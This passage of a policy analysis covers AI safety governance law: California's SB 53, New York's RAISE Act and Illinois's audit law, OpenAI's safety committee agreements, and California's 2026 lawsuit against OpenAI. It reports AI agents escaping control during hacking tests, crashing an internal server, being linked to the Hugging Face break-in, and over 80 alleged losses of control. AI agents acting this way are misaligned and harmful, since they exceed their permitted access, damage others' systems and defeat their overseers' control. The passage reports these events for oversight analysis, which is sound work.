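Under Measure 8.2, management should ensure that the people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Information is the most important of these for a council, while computing power matters more to the specialists below it, who can't test thoroughly for dangerous abilities without it.

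Under Measure 8.3, signs of a healthy risk culture include leaders who explain the rules to staff, incentives that don't reward excessive risk, freedom to challenge decisions, and no retaliation against people who report concerns. Companies can survey staff on whether they feel comfortable speaking up. For example, surveys from before and after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers would be better evidence than either side's public statements of whether their colleagues became afraid to talk.

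Much of this is easy to put on paper. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, has a ready-made section for each of the three measures. It is a useful guide for a company that wants to carry out the measures, but a company could also adapt all three sections without changing who makes the decisions.

### California's framework and reporting channel

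SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* lists ten things the framework must describe, including the company's internal governance practices for making sure it carries out the rest. The law does not specify who should review a model, whether the reviewers can stop a launch, or what the company must tell its directors.

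*California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to let certain employees report serious dangers anonymously, and to give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. The developer must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. It need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

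This could matter more to a council than the governance clause does. Suppose OpenAI's chief executive launched a model against the Safety Advisory Group's advice, which the company's rules let him do without telling the directors. An employee who believed in good faith that the launch created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe could report it through the anonymous channel, and the company would have to tell the directors within about three months. The model would have been in public use for weeks by then, but the directors could still withdraw it.

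The channel is open to only some workers. The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a problem may not qualify. Legislators removed contractors from the protections late in the process, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argued that such changes left much less protection than the law appears to offer.

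SB 53's protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. It doesn't cover conversations with an outside evaluator. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he dealt with METR, and the law would probably give him little help on that point, even though he did the kind of work it is meant to cover.

Analysts disagree about how well California can check what companies publish under SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as leaving companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It also argues that California needs to strengthen its means of evaluation. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the law lacks a systematic way to verify compliance,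 so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The critics are more persuasive on internal governance, because although the attorney general can investigate a suspected lie about a council, no official routinely checks whether the council met or what it recommended.

SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, called that a mistake. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Late amendments had narrowed the definitions of several kinds of incident to cases that cause harm.

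### New York's new office and the Illinois audit

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment brought the Act closer to California's law and limited the heavier duties to companies above a revenue threshold. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will administer the Act, and this enforcer is the Act's main novelty for internal governance. The department supervises banks and insurers, so its staff are used to asking how a company's risk committee works in practice.

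Illinois goes further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the whistleblower rules and the requirement to file a disclosure statement with the state take effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements don't take effect until January 2028.

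The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest. Every year it will examine the company's internal controls and assess whether the company substantially complied with the law. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

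The Illinois audit is similar to Anthropic's yearly outside review, but it is compulsory and part of the result is public. How useful it is for checking a council will depend on what auditors count as an internal control. If a company commits in its framework to having a council review every major launch, an auditor can check whether the council did so, but the auditor has much less to test if the framework never mentions the council.

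### The agreements over OpenAI's committee

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business so that its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new for-profit company. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and in return it accepted safety conditions, which the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out in detail.

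- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Its chair can't sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings.
- The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions on safety and security.
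- On these questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.

On paper, this is a kind of approval power that the Safety Advisory Group lacks. It belongs to directors, so it does not make the group stronger, but it means that they too can act on the group's recommendation.

The California attorney general can enforce the agreement in San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI can't end it without his consent. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits under state law. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to. Employees and members of the Safety Advisory Group are not parties to the California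 agreement, so anyone among them who thought OpenAI had broken it would normally have to persuade an attorney general to act.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model. Its requests for more information had also delayed other models, and he said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocates who opposed the restructuring, reported his testimony and found it encouraging. The testimony is better evidence than OpenAI's announcements of its 2026 pauses, because Kolter gave it in court and described particular uses of the power. But the models, dates and reasons are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee stopped something dangerous or only asked for a little more testing.

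The agreement gives the committee weaker rights to information. Kolter is entitled to the information that the company's directors receive, including on safety. If executives don't tell those directors about an override, this clause doesn't entitle him to hear about it. OpenAI has not published the contract that creates the approval right. The committee is made up of part-time directors, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff.

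Not For Private Gain reports that in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a hacking test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". OpenAI paused its hacking tests after the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, then resumed them three days later. The committee could have intervened, because its remit covers safety practices in model development, but it isn't known whether anyone told it about these events. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

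OpenAI has met another of the conditions, which gave it a year to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano was appointed on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors are now independent of the company's board.

### Why a weak council can comply

A company covered by SB 53 might write in its framework that no frontier model may launch until its council agrees. If its chief executive then launches one over the council's objection, the company has broken its own framework. If it keeps telling the public that it follows the framework, it may also have made an unlawful false statement.

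The second company writes that its council "may provide input" to the chief executive. The chief executive ignores that input every time, and the company has still complied. The first company's lawyers may therefore suggest similar wording.

OpenAI's two sets of rules show how this can happen. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI can be penalized under SB 53 for violating its newer Frontier Governance Framework, but that only the older Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI could therefore more easily sideline the group without violating the framework it wrote to comply with the law.

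It would still take some legal risk. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework contains many statements on that subject. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the law. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, one maximum penalty would be about 0.2% of annual revenue.

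Publication still lets investors, customers and legislators see that a council is weak, if the company describes it honestly. A company that weakens the council further in its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Google's executives on the Advanced Technology Review Council never had to explain themselves in this way. The law addresses part of the ethics-washing complaint by making it harder to pretend that a council has power, but it doesn't require a company to give the council power.

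### California's case against OpenAI

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known, although watchdogs have accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The most important enforcement action so far relies on older laws that are not specific to AI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena in the state's investigation, and the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026. The title page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law.

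The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports.

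No court has yet tested these allegations. If the state wins, it could get penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the profits from the conduct, and an order to change how OpenAI works. The order would matter most for internal oversight, because a judge could require particular checks before dangerous tests, while SB 53 leaves those checks to the company.

The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. This is a discouraging sign for the 2025 agreement, which was supposed to give the same attorney general regular meetings and timely information. A lawsuit gives him stronger tools. If the case goes forward, the state can seek the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and the committee's papers, and question witnesses under oath about who read the warnings in June.

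Two days after the state filed the suit, the Governor of California announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).
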